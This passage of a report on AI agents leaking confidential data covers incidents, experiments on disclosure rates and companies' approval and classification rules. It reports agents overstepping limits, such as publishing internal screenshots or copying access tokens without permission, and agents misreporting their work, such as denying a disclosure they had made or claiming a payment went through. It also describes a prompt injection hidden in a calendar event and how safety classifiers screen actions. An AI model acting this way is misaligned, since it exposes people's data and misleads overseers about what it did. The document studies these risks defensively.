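The site had been running for only about a week when Olejnik described the case, so someone noticed the assessment within about a week of its publication. Taking it down would stop new readers from seeing it, but people who track attackers for a living are quite likely to save what they read. If the attackers saw it, they would still know what the firm had learned about them.

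### Saved commands and open apps

Sometimes the design of the product exposes data without the agent choosing where to send it. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command. The user can also approve a command permanently, and Claude Code saves it in a file. The user is agreeing only to let the command run, but if it contains a password, the file does too, and a developer who publishes the project may publish that file with it. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials leaked this way in 1,994 public repositories.

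Apps that people build with an AI model can have a similar problem. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reports that researchers could open 35,578 Grok-built apps without signing in. Some exposed internal data from X and 31 other organisations. Many people build apps for anyone to use, so the 35,578 figure is not a count of leaks.

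Owners can replace the credentials in both cases, and can close an app to strangers once they know that it is open.

### Obstacle, workaround, wider destination

The PixelLeak agents ran into an obstacle, found a helpful workaround, and sent the information further than the user intended. The other cases partly follow this pattern.

| Case | Obstacle | What went too far | Time to discovery | Available remedy |
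|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelLeak | Reviewers could not see private images | Screenshots went to public repositories | About two months at one company | Delete the images, replace visible passwords |
| Anthropic, access token | None reported | The token went to a shared cluster | Not given | Cancel the token |
| Anthropic, script | None reported | The agent tried to use a code-sharing site | Not given | Block the command |
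| Missing configuration file | The agent could not find one file | It read all the settings | Up to 10 sessions | Replace passwords and tokens |
| ClawdINT | None | Internal intelligence went to an open website | About a week at most | Take down the assessment |

Only PixelLeak and the configuration-file case clearly began with the agent failing at the normal way of doing its task. The software around the agent could have recorded that failure. That would be a good moment to pause and ask the user, particularly if the agent next plans to create a public page or search for passwords. Answering would take the user a few seconds, and the task had already stalled. A pause after failures would not have stopped the agent on ClawdINT, because that agent succeeded at everything it tried.

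The cases also show why guarding the usual route is not enough. A company that scans its own GitHub organisation checks where its developers are supposed to put their work, but an agent that cannot put its work there may put it somewhere the company has never considered.

### How common are such leaks?

Nobody can calculate a leak rate from these reports. The Hacker News notes that Glow has not published how it found or counted the images, and nobody knows how many review screenshots agents handled correctly over the same period. The 13,000 leaked screenshots would be 1.3% of the total if agents prepared a million, but 26% if they prepared 50,000.

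GitGuardian measured the rate of one kind of leak, secrets in public code. In 2025, the rate was 3.2% for commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. GitGuardian cautions against treating the difference as a failure of the tool. Developers who use Claude Code may work on different projects or check their work less carefully. Because the figures cover only secrets in public code, they cannot be used to estimate how often an agent emails the wrong person.

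Evidence of misuse is just as limited. Glow has not said whether anyone other than its own researchers downloaded the images. A separate study suggests that strangers do sometimes exploit what people send to AI services. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used services between July and November, each containing decoy credentials and unique web addresses. Outsiders opened some of the addresses and used some of the credentials for Amazon's cloud. Dragos reported signs that attackers had broken into providers and that some companies in marketplaces for running AI models had read customers' prompts without authorisation. The study tracked only decoys, so it does not show that anyone misused the data in the incidents above, but it suggests that a password may not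 be safe even if only an AI company received it.

Glow, Apiiro, GitGuardian and Dragos all sell security products, and Glow says its own software can stop the agent behavior it found. The companies therefore have a reason to look for large numbers and publish the most alarming examples, but that doesn't make the incidents false. GitHub's public discussions confirm that its command-line tool could not attach images, and other researchers could repeat the Minesweeper test, though the totals are harder to check.

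The reports also overrepresent leaks that outsiders can find. Glow could search for the screenshots, and Apiiro for Claude Code's saved files, because both were public. Companies can see more of what their own agents do, but they too can record only what somebody notices. Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions to test its approval system, all from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. If an agent emails a contract to the wrong customer and the customer says nothing, there is no public page for a researcher to find, and the company may never know.

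## Experiments: when agents disclose and whether it can be caught in time

Experiments can count leaks that would otherwise go unreported, because researchers choose the confidential material and record what the agent sends. Several studies from 2026 did this with ordinary office and customer-service tasks, mostly without an attacker.

### Most first leaks come early

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied groups of agents that share a task. One agent may plan the work while others look up records or write the result, and some are not cleared to see everything. The study used 485 scenarios from corporate, financial, healthcare and legal work. To study timing, Ogundoyin and Ikram ran each scenario twice with different confidential values, for up to 20 turns, using the open model Qwen3-32B. They recorded 311 first disclosures in 970 runs.

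| Turns | First disclosures | Share of total | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 6.1% | 19 |
| 2 to 3 | 188 | 60.5% | 94 |
| 4 to 5 | 16 | 5.1% | 8 |
| 6 to 10 | 19 | 6.1% | 4 |
| 11 to 20 | 69 | 22.2% | 7 |

A supervisor who first looked at the log after turn 5 would have been too late for 223 of the 311 disclosures (72%). Stopping every run after turn 3 could have prevented only a third of them. Reviewing the log at the end of the task prevents none, though it can shorten the exposure window, which mainly helps with passwords and keys.

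The exact turn matters less than these figures suggest, because the researchers scripted the kind of exchange at each turn. In some turns, one agent asked another to confirm or restate a particular value. Agents disclosed the value in 26% of those turns, compared with 1% to 3% of other turns. About 85% of first disclosures happened in these confirmation turns. If the script had put these requests later, the leaks would probably have come later too. It is therefore better to check when someone asks for a confidential value than at a fixed turn.

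Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for secrets that a recipient could work out from messages that did not state them. They confirmed none in about 179,000 checks. The secrets in this experiment got out because an agent stated them, but other tasks could let a recipient work secrets out, as the two salary averages did.

Agents that run for weeks leak more steadily. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) gave each of 2,533 agents an invented owner with about 97 private details, then let the agents post on a simulated discussion site for 25 simulated days. About 2,500 of the 111,209 posts and replies leaked private information, and the total rose steadily throughout. A reply leaked 12.8% of the time if the previous reply had leaked, and 1.6% of the time if it had not.

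Priyanshu and colleagues attribute this to peer pressure. The subject of the thread may explain some of it, since a thread for introductions invites everyone to give personal details. The leak rate was over 16% in the community for introductions and under 2% in some technical ones. Either way, monitoring after the fact is more useful here than in a short task, because it can remove the other agents from the thread even though it cannot take back the first leak.

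*PRISM* (2026) describes a detector that runs while a model generates text, so that it can intervene before the agent has finished writing. In a test with four agents working in sequence, the detector first reacted to the planning agent in 72% of the tasks it interrupted, before any agent had requested a secret. An alarm at that stage is early enough to prevent the leak, but it is a prediction, and it is useful only if it seldom interrupts harmless tasks. The test was also small, with 78 messages between agents.

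### Passwords and judgement calls

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly tested agents on 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and writing public help pages. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report the results for three unnamed large models in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every task 10 times with each model, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and scored the runs against a list of specific questions, such as whether an email contained an access key.

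The agents met between 80% and 100% of the safety criteria, depending on the model, the institute and the set of tasks. But they completed the whole task correctly without breaking any safety rule in only 15% to 58% of runs. An agent can meet nine of ten criteria in a run and still send a customer's details to the wrong person.

Reviewers who read a sample of the runs found that agents generally recognised passwords and access keys as sensitive. The agents did worse when sensitivity depended on the reader. For example, some copied customer information from internal support tickets, where it belongs, into public text. Others included a user's access token in an email to a colleague, perhaps because the email stayed within the company.

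In another task, a pushy customer with a late laptop order demanded the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to give. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models both handled the order correctly and broke a safety rule every time, while the third never broke one.

The agents did not reliably protect credentials either. One task was to copy build settings from a private code repository to a public one, and the files contained deployment tokens, login keys and internal server addresses. In the Korean institute's runs, no model was fully safe more than 10% of the time. The score combines obvious secrets with less obvious ones, so it does not show which the agents disclosed.

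Ogundoyin and Ikram found a similar difference when they ran their scenarios with Gemini 3.7 Flash. In at most 3.7% of cases, it passed structured items, such as social security and phone numbers, to agents that should not have had them. The rate was 28% for confidential strategy, 36% for internal notes and 64% for criminal history. Agents tend to be most careful with replaceable secrets, such as passwords and keys, and less careful with facts about people and plans, which nobody can cancel after a leak.

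### The agent that denied its own disclosure

In one of the refund tasks, the shop had marked the customer as a critical risk in its records and put them on a watchlist. The agent had to refer the case to a supervisor without telling the customer about these flags, and it stated this rule correctly in its recorded reasoning. It then sent the customer a message that began properly but later listed the risk level, the watchlist entry and the shop's concerns about earlier refunds. Afterwards, it reported that it had informed the customer without revealing the flags.

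The end of the message reads like a note for the supervisor, so the agent may have put it there by mistake and not meant to deceive anyone. Either way, a shop manager who read only the agent's report would have no reason to check the message or contact the customer, and the disclosure could go unnoticed until the customer mentioned it.

Baek and colleagues describe other false reports. One agent said that a flight payment had gone through, although the browser had shown no confirmation, and then added the flights to the user's calendar. Another told a new employee that the staff handbook was attached to an email that had no attachment. The researchers do not estimate how often agents make such claims. They recommend checking the recorded actions, which is how the scoring model caught the missing handbook.

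### Signs of what was removed

An agent can also remove a secret from a document and then mention what it removed. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026) call this a revision trace in *Nothing to See Here*. In one real conversation, a user asked a chatbot to remove a password from some code before sending it to someone else. The chatbot replaced the password but included the original password in a comment explaining the change.

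The researchers first searched three public collections of chatbot conversations and found 26,753 requests for revisions. Of the revised replies, 8.8% contained a trace. In the largest collection, the rate was 37% when the user withdrew an item without replacing it.

They then built a test of 100 writing tasks and ran it on six models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the user asked for an item and later withdrew it, 57% of the chatbot replies and 50% of the agents' replies mentioned the edit. Many of these mentions were vague. A reader who had only the delivered text could identify the withdrawn item in about 13% of all cases, and in 19% of cases where the item was personal information. The reader recovered none of the withdrawn credentials, though only 6 of the 200 items were credentials. Even a vague mention can do harm, because a recipient who reads "I removed the medical detail"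 learns that there was one.

Revision traces are among the easier leaks to catch before sending. Most of them were in the remarks before or after the requested text. A person who copies only the text into an email leaves those remarks out, but an agent that forwards its whole reply sends them too. Models still left traces in 36% of cases after being warned that the recipient would get the entire reply. Deleting the sentence that mentioned the edit worked much better. Among 1,239 texts with a trace, it reduced the number from which a reader could recover the item from 303 to 24, while deleting a different sentence of similar length reduced it only to 293.

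Naming the forbidden item at the start only partly solves the problem. In a matched comparison, 36% of texts mentioned the exclusion when the user stated it in the first message, compared with 65% when the user withdrew the item later. If the task does not require the item, it is safer never to give it to the agent.

### Do more useful agents leak more?

A low leak rate may only mean that the agent did little work. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured both leaks and useful work. They wrote 125 simulated office tasks in which an agent searched sources such as email, chat and meeting notes and then sent someone a message. In the standard version, the agent could find four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) describes one of the failures, in which an agent negotiating a software renewal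 gave the vendor the usage figures it needed, but also the company's negotiating tactics, contingency budget and plan to buy another company.

The nine models, from 2024 and 2025, disclosed at least one forbidden item in between 15.8% (DeepSeek-R1) and 50.9% (Grok-3) of tasks. But DeepSeek-R1 also gave recipients only 53% of the items they needed, while Grok-3 gave them 95%. Across the results, the share of needed items that an agent gave recipients correlated at about 0.4 with both measures of leakage.

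More useful agents tend to leak more, but the correlation of 0.4 is moderate. Differences in usefulness account for about 16% of the variation in leakage (0.4 squared). GPT-4.1 conveyed almost as many needed items as Grok-3 but leaked in about half as many tasks (26%). In Singapore's runs of the joint test, the safest model was also the most accurate. Developers therefore need not accept the leaks to get a useful agent.

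When the researchers told GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, the share of tasks with a leak fell from 28% to 21%, but the share of needed items it conveyed also fell, from 93% to 81%. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 both conveyed and leaked more than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that the smaller versions leaked less because they often missed the sensitive details in long documents. Current models may behave differently.

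### A lookup that hid the second customer

Even a careful agent can disclose the wrong person's data if its tools do not show that two people match the same details. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, changed a standard test in which an agent serves an online shop's customers. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one asking for help. The shop's lookup tool returned only the first match.

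When the wrong customer came first in the records, 13 agents revealed details of that person's account, such as an email address or order number, in about 92% of conversations. In about a quarter, they also changed that account, for example by cancelling an order. When the right customer came first, the agents made neither mistake.

The tool gave no hint that another customer existed, so better judgement would have helped only if the agent had questioned every match. More generally, Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup gives the same results whether there is one matching record or two, an agent is exactly as likely to act in either case before it asks a question. In related tests, the newest Claude and GPT models always opened a second record when the tool reported that there was one. In the shop, where the tool did not report the second record, the two newest models tested changed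 the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

Showing the agent both customers reduced leaks, but they still occurred in 30% of conversations because agents often read both profiles to tell the customers apart. Hiding part of each street address reduced leaks to 8%, but agents then asked customers which address was theirs and named the other person's street in 64% of conversations. The best lookup returned nothing until the customer supplied a matching street. With truthful customers who knew their address, it prevented both kinds of mistake, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer.

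The 92% figure applies only when two customers share a name and postcode and the tool shows the wrong one. Many real lookup tools also leave out results without indicating it, but nearly all of those return at least ten results, so they would have shown both customers. When the mistake happens, the shop can often correct the order, but it cannot undo the disclosure.

### Why the rates differ so much

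The security company Cyberhaven reported one of the highest disclosure rates. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), agents running on five AI models disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated tasks. The agents used confidential board papers and internal reports to write performance reports for the public, according to a Chinese-language news report, 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026). The models, which included Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1, leaked information even when the prompt explicitly asked for confidentiality.

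Cyberhaven sells data security, so it benefits from a high figure. The task also made leaks likely, because the agent had to write a public document from confidential ones. The result is a reason not to rely on a prompt for that kind of work, but it does not mean that agents leak in 87% of ordinary tasks.

The studies also count different things.

| Study | What counts as a leak | Rate |
|---|---|---|
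| Priyanshu and colleagues | A reply on the simulated site contains a private detail | 1.8% of replies |
| Zhang and colleagues | A reader can identify the withdrawn item | About 13% of texts |
| Fu and colleagues | At least one forbidden item is in the message | 16% to 51% of tasks |
| Ogundoyin and Ikram | A secret appears anywhere it should not, including internal messages | 61% to 63% of scenarios |
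| Business Quarter, on Cyberhaven | Confidential information is disclosed in a publishing task | 87% of tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues | The customer sees details of the other account | About 92% of conversations, if the wrong record comes first |

Even a single set of runs can produce two quite different rates. In *CI-Work*, GPT-5 disclosed 11% of the forbidden items but leaked at least one in 28% of tasks. If each of the four items in a task had an independent 11.2% chance of getting out, the chance of at least one leak would be:

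1 − 0.888^4 ≈ 0.38

The actual figure was lower because the leaks tended to occur in the same tasks. A company worried about how much data is exposed in total might prefer the first rate, but the second is more useful if a single leaked item would be a serious breach.

GPT-5 leaked more when the user stressed that the task was important and asked it to be thorough. When the user listed sources to consult without first removing sensitive ones, the share of tasks with a leak nearly doubled, and the agent conveyed less of what the recipient needed.

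Marking information as private reduces leaks much more in some models than in others. On the simulated discussion site, an instruction not to disclose private information reduced GPT-5's leaking posts from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102.

How often agents leak also depends on the recipient. In *CI-Work*, GPT-4.1 leaked in 43% of tasks that involved reporting to a superior but in only 8% of those addressed to someone outside the company. Most of the other models also leaked less often to outsiders than to superiors. This is preferable because a leak inside the company is easier to contain.

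Some of the variation comes from the framework that runs the model. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same Qwen model on the same scenarios in eight agent frameworks, and the leak rate ranged from 0.3% of recorded events with Google's framework to 43% with AutoGen. A company that chooses an agent by its model's leak rate could get a very different rate after connecting the model to its own software.

### The harm that follows

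Apart from the public conversations that Zhang and colleagues searched, these studies used simulated tasks, mostly with invented people and companies. Nobody lost a job, a negotiation or money because of what the agents sent. The experiments end when the message goes out or soon afterwards, so they do not show whether a recipient would have noticed the secret, saved it, passed it on or used it, or whether the owner could have persuaded the recipient to delete it. Most of the scores also count a leaked order number the same as a leaked illness.

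Every task was also designed to include secrets. An agent that mostly does work that involves no secrets would have fewer opportunities to leak, but no one can estimate how many from these tests.

Simulated people and places can also affect the results. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the model playing the user began to act like an assistant and offered to help the agent. In the flight-booking task, some agents said they were in a test, and one invented a booking instead of retrying the website. Models also did much of the scoring, so Priyanshu and colleagues treat their leak counts as an upper limit.

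Researchers could measure some of the later harm by placing decoys, like the keys planted on GitHub, in realistic tasks. This would work for a password or a private web address, but not for a medical history, which a person can read and act on without leaving any record.

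## Rule texts: how safety schemes classify disclosure

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, and few users want to approve them all. Companies that build agents therefore sort actions into classes. Some actions run immediately, some wait for the user's approval, and some are never allowed. If the rules put sending an email in the same class as reading a file, which runs immediately, the email goes out before anyone has looked at it.

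Some rules list disclosure among several actions that are hard to reverse, others single it out, and one widely used set of labels has none that properly fits it.

### Four labels for tools

The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to tools. A server is a program that offers tools, such as one for searching a mailbox, and a client is the application in which the agent runs. Since March 2025, the author of a server has been able to attach four labels to each tool. A 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains them:

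- Read-only: the tool does not change anything.
- Destructive: the tool may delete or overwrite something, as opposed to only adding to it.
- Idempotent: using the tool twice with the same values has no more effect than using it once.
- Open-world: the tool deals with outside parties, not just a closed system.

A client can use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. For example, it might skip confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning before running a destructive one. The labels are optional, and the protocol treats an unlabeled tool as the riskiest kind by default. But many servers omit the labels, and some clients do not strictly apply this default.

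The first three labels concern changes, and disclosure often changes nothing that they cover. An author who followed the definitions could label four common tools like this:

| Tool | Read-only? | Destructive? | Open-world? | What gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a local file | No | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Send an email | No | No, it only adds a message | Yes | The message and any attachments |
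| Share a file by link | No | No, it only adds a link | Yes | Access to the file |
| Fetch a web page | Yes | Does not apply | Yes | The address, with any data in it |

The blog post advises marking a tool as non-destructive if it only adds something. A client that warned only about destructive tools would therefore warn the user before an agent deleted an old draft, even if a backup existed, but not before it emailed the draft to a stranger. A stricter client that asked before using any tool not marked read-only would catch the email but miss a read-only page fetch, which can send a private detail to whoever runs the site.

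The open-world label covers both the email and the fetch, but it also covers many harmless tools. Outreach's *Tool Annotations*, the documentation of a sales software company, marks all of the company's tools as open-world because they contact its own servers. It also describes read-only tools as safe to approve automatically. That is probably true of Outreach's tools, since the data they search is already on those servers, but it would not be true of a tool that can fetch any web page.

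The labels' accuracy also depends on the honesty of the server's author. When the protocol's developers first discussed the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. The developers decided to call the labels hints, which a client must not rely on unless it trusts the server. A hostile server can mark a tool as read-only and still use it to delete the user's files. Guaranteeing that a tool cannot send data out requires blocking its network access or running it in isolation.

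### The lethal trifecta

A tool's danger also depends on what else the agent can do. A tool that searches a mailbox discloses nothing to outsiders if the agent has no way to contact them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, coined "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

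The Model Context Protocol post describes a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent read the event through a calendar tool, and it could send information out through another tool that let it run any code on the user's computer. Users often combine tools from several servers, so whoever wrote the calendar tool could not have known that the agent would also have the code-running tool.

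An ordinary email account can give an agent all three abilities. The agent can read a private inbox, receive messages from anyone, and reply.

A reader of Willison's newsletter suggested a rule based on the trifecta. Once an agent had read untrusted content, the client would treat the session as tainted and block or require approval for any action that could send data out. An agent that had looked up hotel prices on an unfamiliar website would then need approval to send an email.

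This rule targets theft, but many leaks involve no attacker. The agents that posted internal screenshots on GitHub, and the one that published a security firm's intelligence on ClawdINT, needed only private material and a way to publish it. A client that intervened only when all three conditions were met might not have stopped those agents.

### Proposals for sensitivity labels

By March 2026, developers had put forward five proposals for new labels or similar features. The one most relevant to disclosure covers trust and sensitivity. GitHub and OpenAI proposed it after finding gaps when they used the protocol in their own products. It would label the data that a tool returns as well as the tool itself. Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, the discussion page of a related proposal, lists labels for sensitive data, private data and signs of malicious activity, along with a record of where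 the data came from. Each document in a set of search results could have its own labels.

A blog post about the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a proposal under which a session's sensitivity can rise but never fall. If an agent reads a public price list, then a patient's record, then a weather forecast, the session stays sensitive after the forecast because the agent still has the record and could put it in the next email. The drawback is that an agent that works all day will probably read something sensitive in the morning, and the client might then prompt the user about every email for the rest of the day.

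The same post describes two simpler labels, one for tools that can send data out and one for tools whose effects the user can undo. These would let a client distinguish sending an email, which is irreversible but destroys nothing, from moving a file to the trash, which is destructive but reversible. Labeling the page fetch correctly would still depend on the author remembering that a web address can contain data.

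The Model Context Protocol lists the proposal on trust and sensitivity as a draft. A group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies is reviewing the ideas, but under its charter it can only make recommendations. The GitHub user kapil8811 has submitted experimental code that also records the kind of data (such as health or financial), where it is going and how severe the outcome could be.

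### Anthropic's rules for auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's classifier replaces most permission prompts. The rules Anthropic described in March 2026 contained more than twenty reasons to block an action, in four groups. The "destroy or exfiltrate" group covered irreversible loss, which included sending internal data outside as well as deleting cloud storage in bulk and overwriting a repository's history. Another group, on crossing trust boundaries, included sending data to a service the user had never mentioned.

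These rules depended on what counted as outside. By default, the classifier treated everything except the repository in which the agent was working as outside, but a company could add its own GitHub organisation, storage and internal services to what was trusted. After checking the reasons to block an action, the classifier checked a short list of exceptions, such as pushing (uploading) code to the branch the agent was working on, and then whether the user had authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, did not authorise deleting them in bulk.

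Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that by August, exfiltration was in a category of actions the classifier should never approve. To send code or secrets somewhere external, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add other actions to the category. For some destructive commands, Anthropic instead gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository has unsaved changes that the command could discard.

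The ban covers only what the classifier flags as exfiltration, which depends on the data and its destination. The rules now distinguish secrets from other information that may be confidential, and say where each may go. Before the agent pushes code or opens a pull request, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A list of trusted organisations would not be enough, because a company's own GitHub organisation can contain public repositories.

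In the March design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the contents of files that the agent had read, so that instructions hidden in a file could not influence it. A classifier with these inputs can check the text of an email that the agent writes into a command, but if the agent attaches a file called notes.txt, the classifier may have little more than the filename to judge by.

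### OpenAI's confirmation rules

OpenAI began with a general rule for Operator, an agent that used a web browser, ranking actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. The *Operator System Card* (2025) lists sending emails, deleting calendar events and making purchases as actions that needed safeguards such as the user's confirmation.

In an early trial without these safeguards, Operator made 13 mistakes on 100 typical requests. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. OpenAI described the other five as to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two cases of removing labels from many emails, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and the wrong item in a food order. The user could correct the reminder if they noticed in time and restore the labels with some patience, but could not retrieve the email.

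ChatGPT agent, which followed in July 2025, also had to ask before actions such as purchases and emails. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports separate results for a group of critical actions: changing permissions on items such as cloud documents, sending high-stakes messages, and completing payments. The first two can disclose information. OpenAI also recognised that the agent might type personal details into an online form without the user expecting it, and tested mistaken sharing separately on eight tasks.

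OpenAI's current guidance for developers who build their own agents with its models defines disclosure much more broadly. Transmission includes any step that shares user data with a third party, such as sending a message, submitting a form, posting, uploading a file or changing who has access. Typing sensitive data into a form counts even if the agent never submits it, which is sensible because a web page can record text as it is typed. Visiting a web address that contains sensitive data also counts, so the guidance covers the page fetch that the protocol's labels leave out.

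The guidance sets three levels of confirmation.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user takes over | The last step of changing a password; bypassing a browser's security warning |
| The agent asks immediately before acting | Sending or posting a message; changing sharing settings; deleting data; making a payment |
| Approval in the original request is enough | Uploading a file; sending sensitive data, if the user approved that specific use |

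The levels do not depend on how much information is at risk. Sending a one-line message to a colleague needs a fresh confirmation, while uploading a file of customer records may not if the original request allowed it. One reason may be that a message represents the user to someone else, so it can do harm even if it contains nothing confidential. The rule on sensitive data reduces this difference, because a user who asked the agent to upload a report but forgot about its medical appendix has arguably not approved sending the appendix.

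When an agent asks for confirmation to share data, it should state what it will share, who will receive it and why. These are close to the elements that determine whether a flow of information is appropriate under contextual integrity. A user who sees only "Send email?" cannot tell if the agent has chosen the wrong contact named John.

A safety checklist from OpenAI lists data transmission, purchases and destructive changes as hard to reverse, and advises developers to keep users in control of them. Developers have to enforce this in their own software, because instructions to the model can fail.

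### How the companies rank harm

Both companies also rate the severity of what their agents do, but they rank leaks differently. When Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, it had a model rate the harm in each from 0 to 10. The example for 10, which meant irreversible harm to the whole company, was leaking a company's entire source code. Deleting rows from a production database, which a live service depends on, was a 7, and overwriting a temporary file was a 0. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

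Ranking the leak above the deletion makes sense if the company has a backup, because it can then restore the rows but not the secrecy of the code. But the examples also differ in size, since the leak involves everything the company has written and the deletion involves some rows in a database. They therefore do not establish that Anthropic would rate a small leak above a large deletion.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classifies behaviour on levels from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples include uploading code, credentials or personal data to unapproved services, and deleting cloud data without approval. Level 4 applies only if the behaviour is part of a broader plan by a model pursuing its own ends. Leaking a company's entire source code by mistake would therefore be level 3, the same level as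 deleting a folder the company could restore.

OpenAI's levels help it find models that disregard their users, and for that purpose the reason for an action matters more than whether anyone can undo it. The levels are much less useful to a company deciding which incident to deal with first. The system card for the earlier GPT-5.6 models has the same definitions and describes a case that is hard to classify. An agent that was supposed to keep a data-processing job running copied access tokens from one machine to another without permission. Whether this disclosed anything depends on who else could read the data on the second machine.

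### Google's browser and Singapore's framework

The security design that Google described in December 2025 for the agent in its Chrome browser limits where data can go. The agent asks the user before sending messages or completing purchases. For each task, Chrome also separates websites the agent may only read from those where it may click and type, and lets it pass data only to the second group. A hostile page outside that group cannot receive what the agent has read elsewhere. But if the group includes the user's webmail, the agent can still send an email to the wrong person.

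Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that a person approve high-stakes actions and irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. This groups disclosure with other irreversible actions, much as OpenAI did for Operator.

### A general rule for irreversible actions

The best argument for a general rule is that the reason to check first is the same for any action that nobody can undo, whether an email, a payment or a deletion. Developers and users can apply such a rule without deciding what is confidential. It also covers harms that a rule about data would miss, such as a £50,000 payment to the wrong company, which may well matter more than a misdirected lunch invitation.

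A general rule that stops an agent before any irreversible action will stop nearly every message, including one that only says "thanks". This will produce a great many prompts, and people who see too many prompts stop reading them. As engineers make other actions more reversible, for instance by keeping backups or delaying payments, disclosures will make up a larger share of the irreversible actions that remain, and the rule doesn't distinguish serious disclosures from trivial ones.

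### A stricter class for disclosure

A backup cannot undo a leak, and the person harmed is often not the user. The customer whose illness appeared in the diagnostic file never agreed to the risk, so the employee's approval may not be enough. This is a good reason for rules that a user cannot waive with one click.

Separate classes also reveal problems that a combined score hides. In tests of office work under its confirmation policy, OpenAI recorded no destructive actions by GPT-6 Astra but a data exfiltration rate of 4.5%. The overall rate of harmful outcomes was 3.0%.

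Much of an agent's work is telling people things, so a ban on sending data outside would stop it from answering customers. Any workable ban has to define exfiltration narrowly. Users may also turn the protection off if it gets in the way too often. Disclosure is not always worse than deletion. Losing the only copy of ten years of research is worse than leaking a key that the owner can cancel in a minute.

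### Judging each flow

A third approach applies contextual integrity to each disclosure before it happens, which lets harmless messages through while stopping harmful ones that use the same tool. Anthropic's check on the destination of a push is a simple version, and OpenAI's confirmations leave the judgement to the user.

It is also the hardest approach to carry out. The check depends on what is in the message, who will read it and what the parties expect of each other, and software often has only part of this information. In joint tests by Singapore and South Korea, agents did worse when sensitivity depended on the reader, and a second model acting as judge may share the weakness. Even a good judge can miss a leak made of several individually harmless messages, like the two salary averages. A company can also predict and audit a ban more easily than a judgement.

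### Three cases

The approaches give different answers in three ordinary cases.

| Case | General rule | Stricter class | Judging the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email confirming a delivery time | Ask | Ask or block, unless the class covers only confidential data | Send |
| A 15-minute key in a support request | Ask, or allow if only lasting harm counts | Block | Remove the key, then send |
| A push to a public repository | Ask, or allow if a push counts as reversible | Block, unless the repository is on an approved list | Depends on the code |

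In the first case, an employee asks an agent to tell a regular supplier that a delivery can come on Tuesday. The supplier needs the information, and it is not secret. Under OpenAI's guidance, the agent would still ask before sending. For one email, asking takes a few seconds and might catch a wrong address. With 200 such emails a week, the employee would probably approve them without reading them, so judging the flow is clearly better if the software can confirm the supplier's address.

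In the second case, an agent copies an error message into a vendor's support form without noticing that it contains a key. The key expires in 15 minutes and can only read a folder of test images. The vendor will have the key forever, but the key will soon be useless. How a general rule treats this case therefore depends on whether "irreversible" refers to the disclosure or to the harm. A strict ban on sending secrets out avoids the question, and it causes almost no inconvenience here because the vendor can fix the error without the key. A rule for deciding what to send can be much stricter than a scale for rating what has already happened, so if the key gets out anyway, the company should not treat the incident as a disaster just because it broke the strictest rule.

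The third case is the most difficult. A developer on an open-source project asks an agent to push a bug fix to a public repository, which is how such projects work. A developer at a bank gives the same instruction, but the agent pushes the bank's internal payment code to a public repository. A general rule might allow both pushes because Git makes them easy to reverse in the next version, but anyone could copy the bank's code before then. A ban on publishing code would protect the bank but stop the open-source developer from working. A list of approved destinations would fix that, but it would not catch a password in a settings file included with the open-source developer's bug fix. Finding the password requires checking the files as well as the destination.

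## Tests of checks made before release

A rule against disclosure has no effect unless something applies it before the message is sent. The user can approve each action, or a second model can judge actions in the user's place. Software can also delay an action until there is more evidence about it, or track where data came from and limit where it may go. Researchers have tested all four kinds of check, mostly by measuring the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that a check lets through.

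### Human approval

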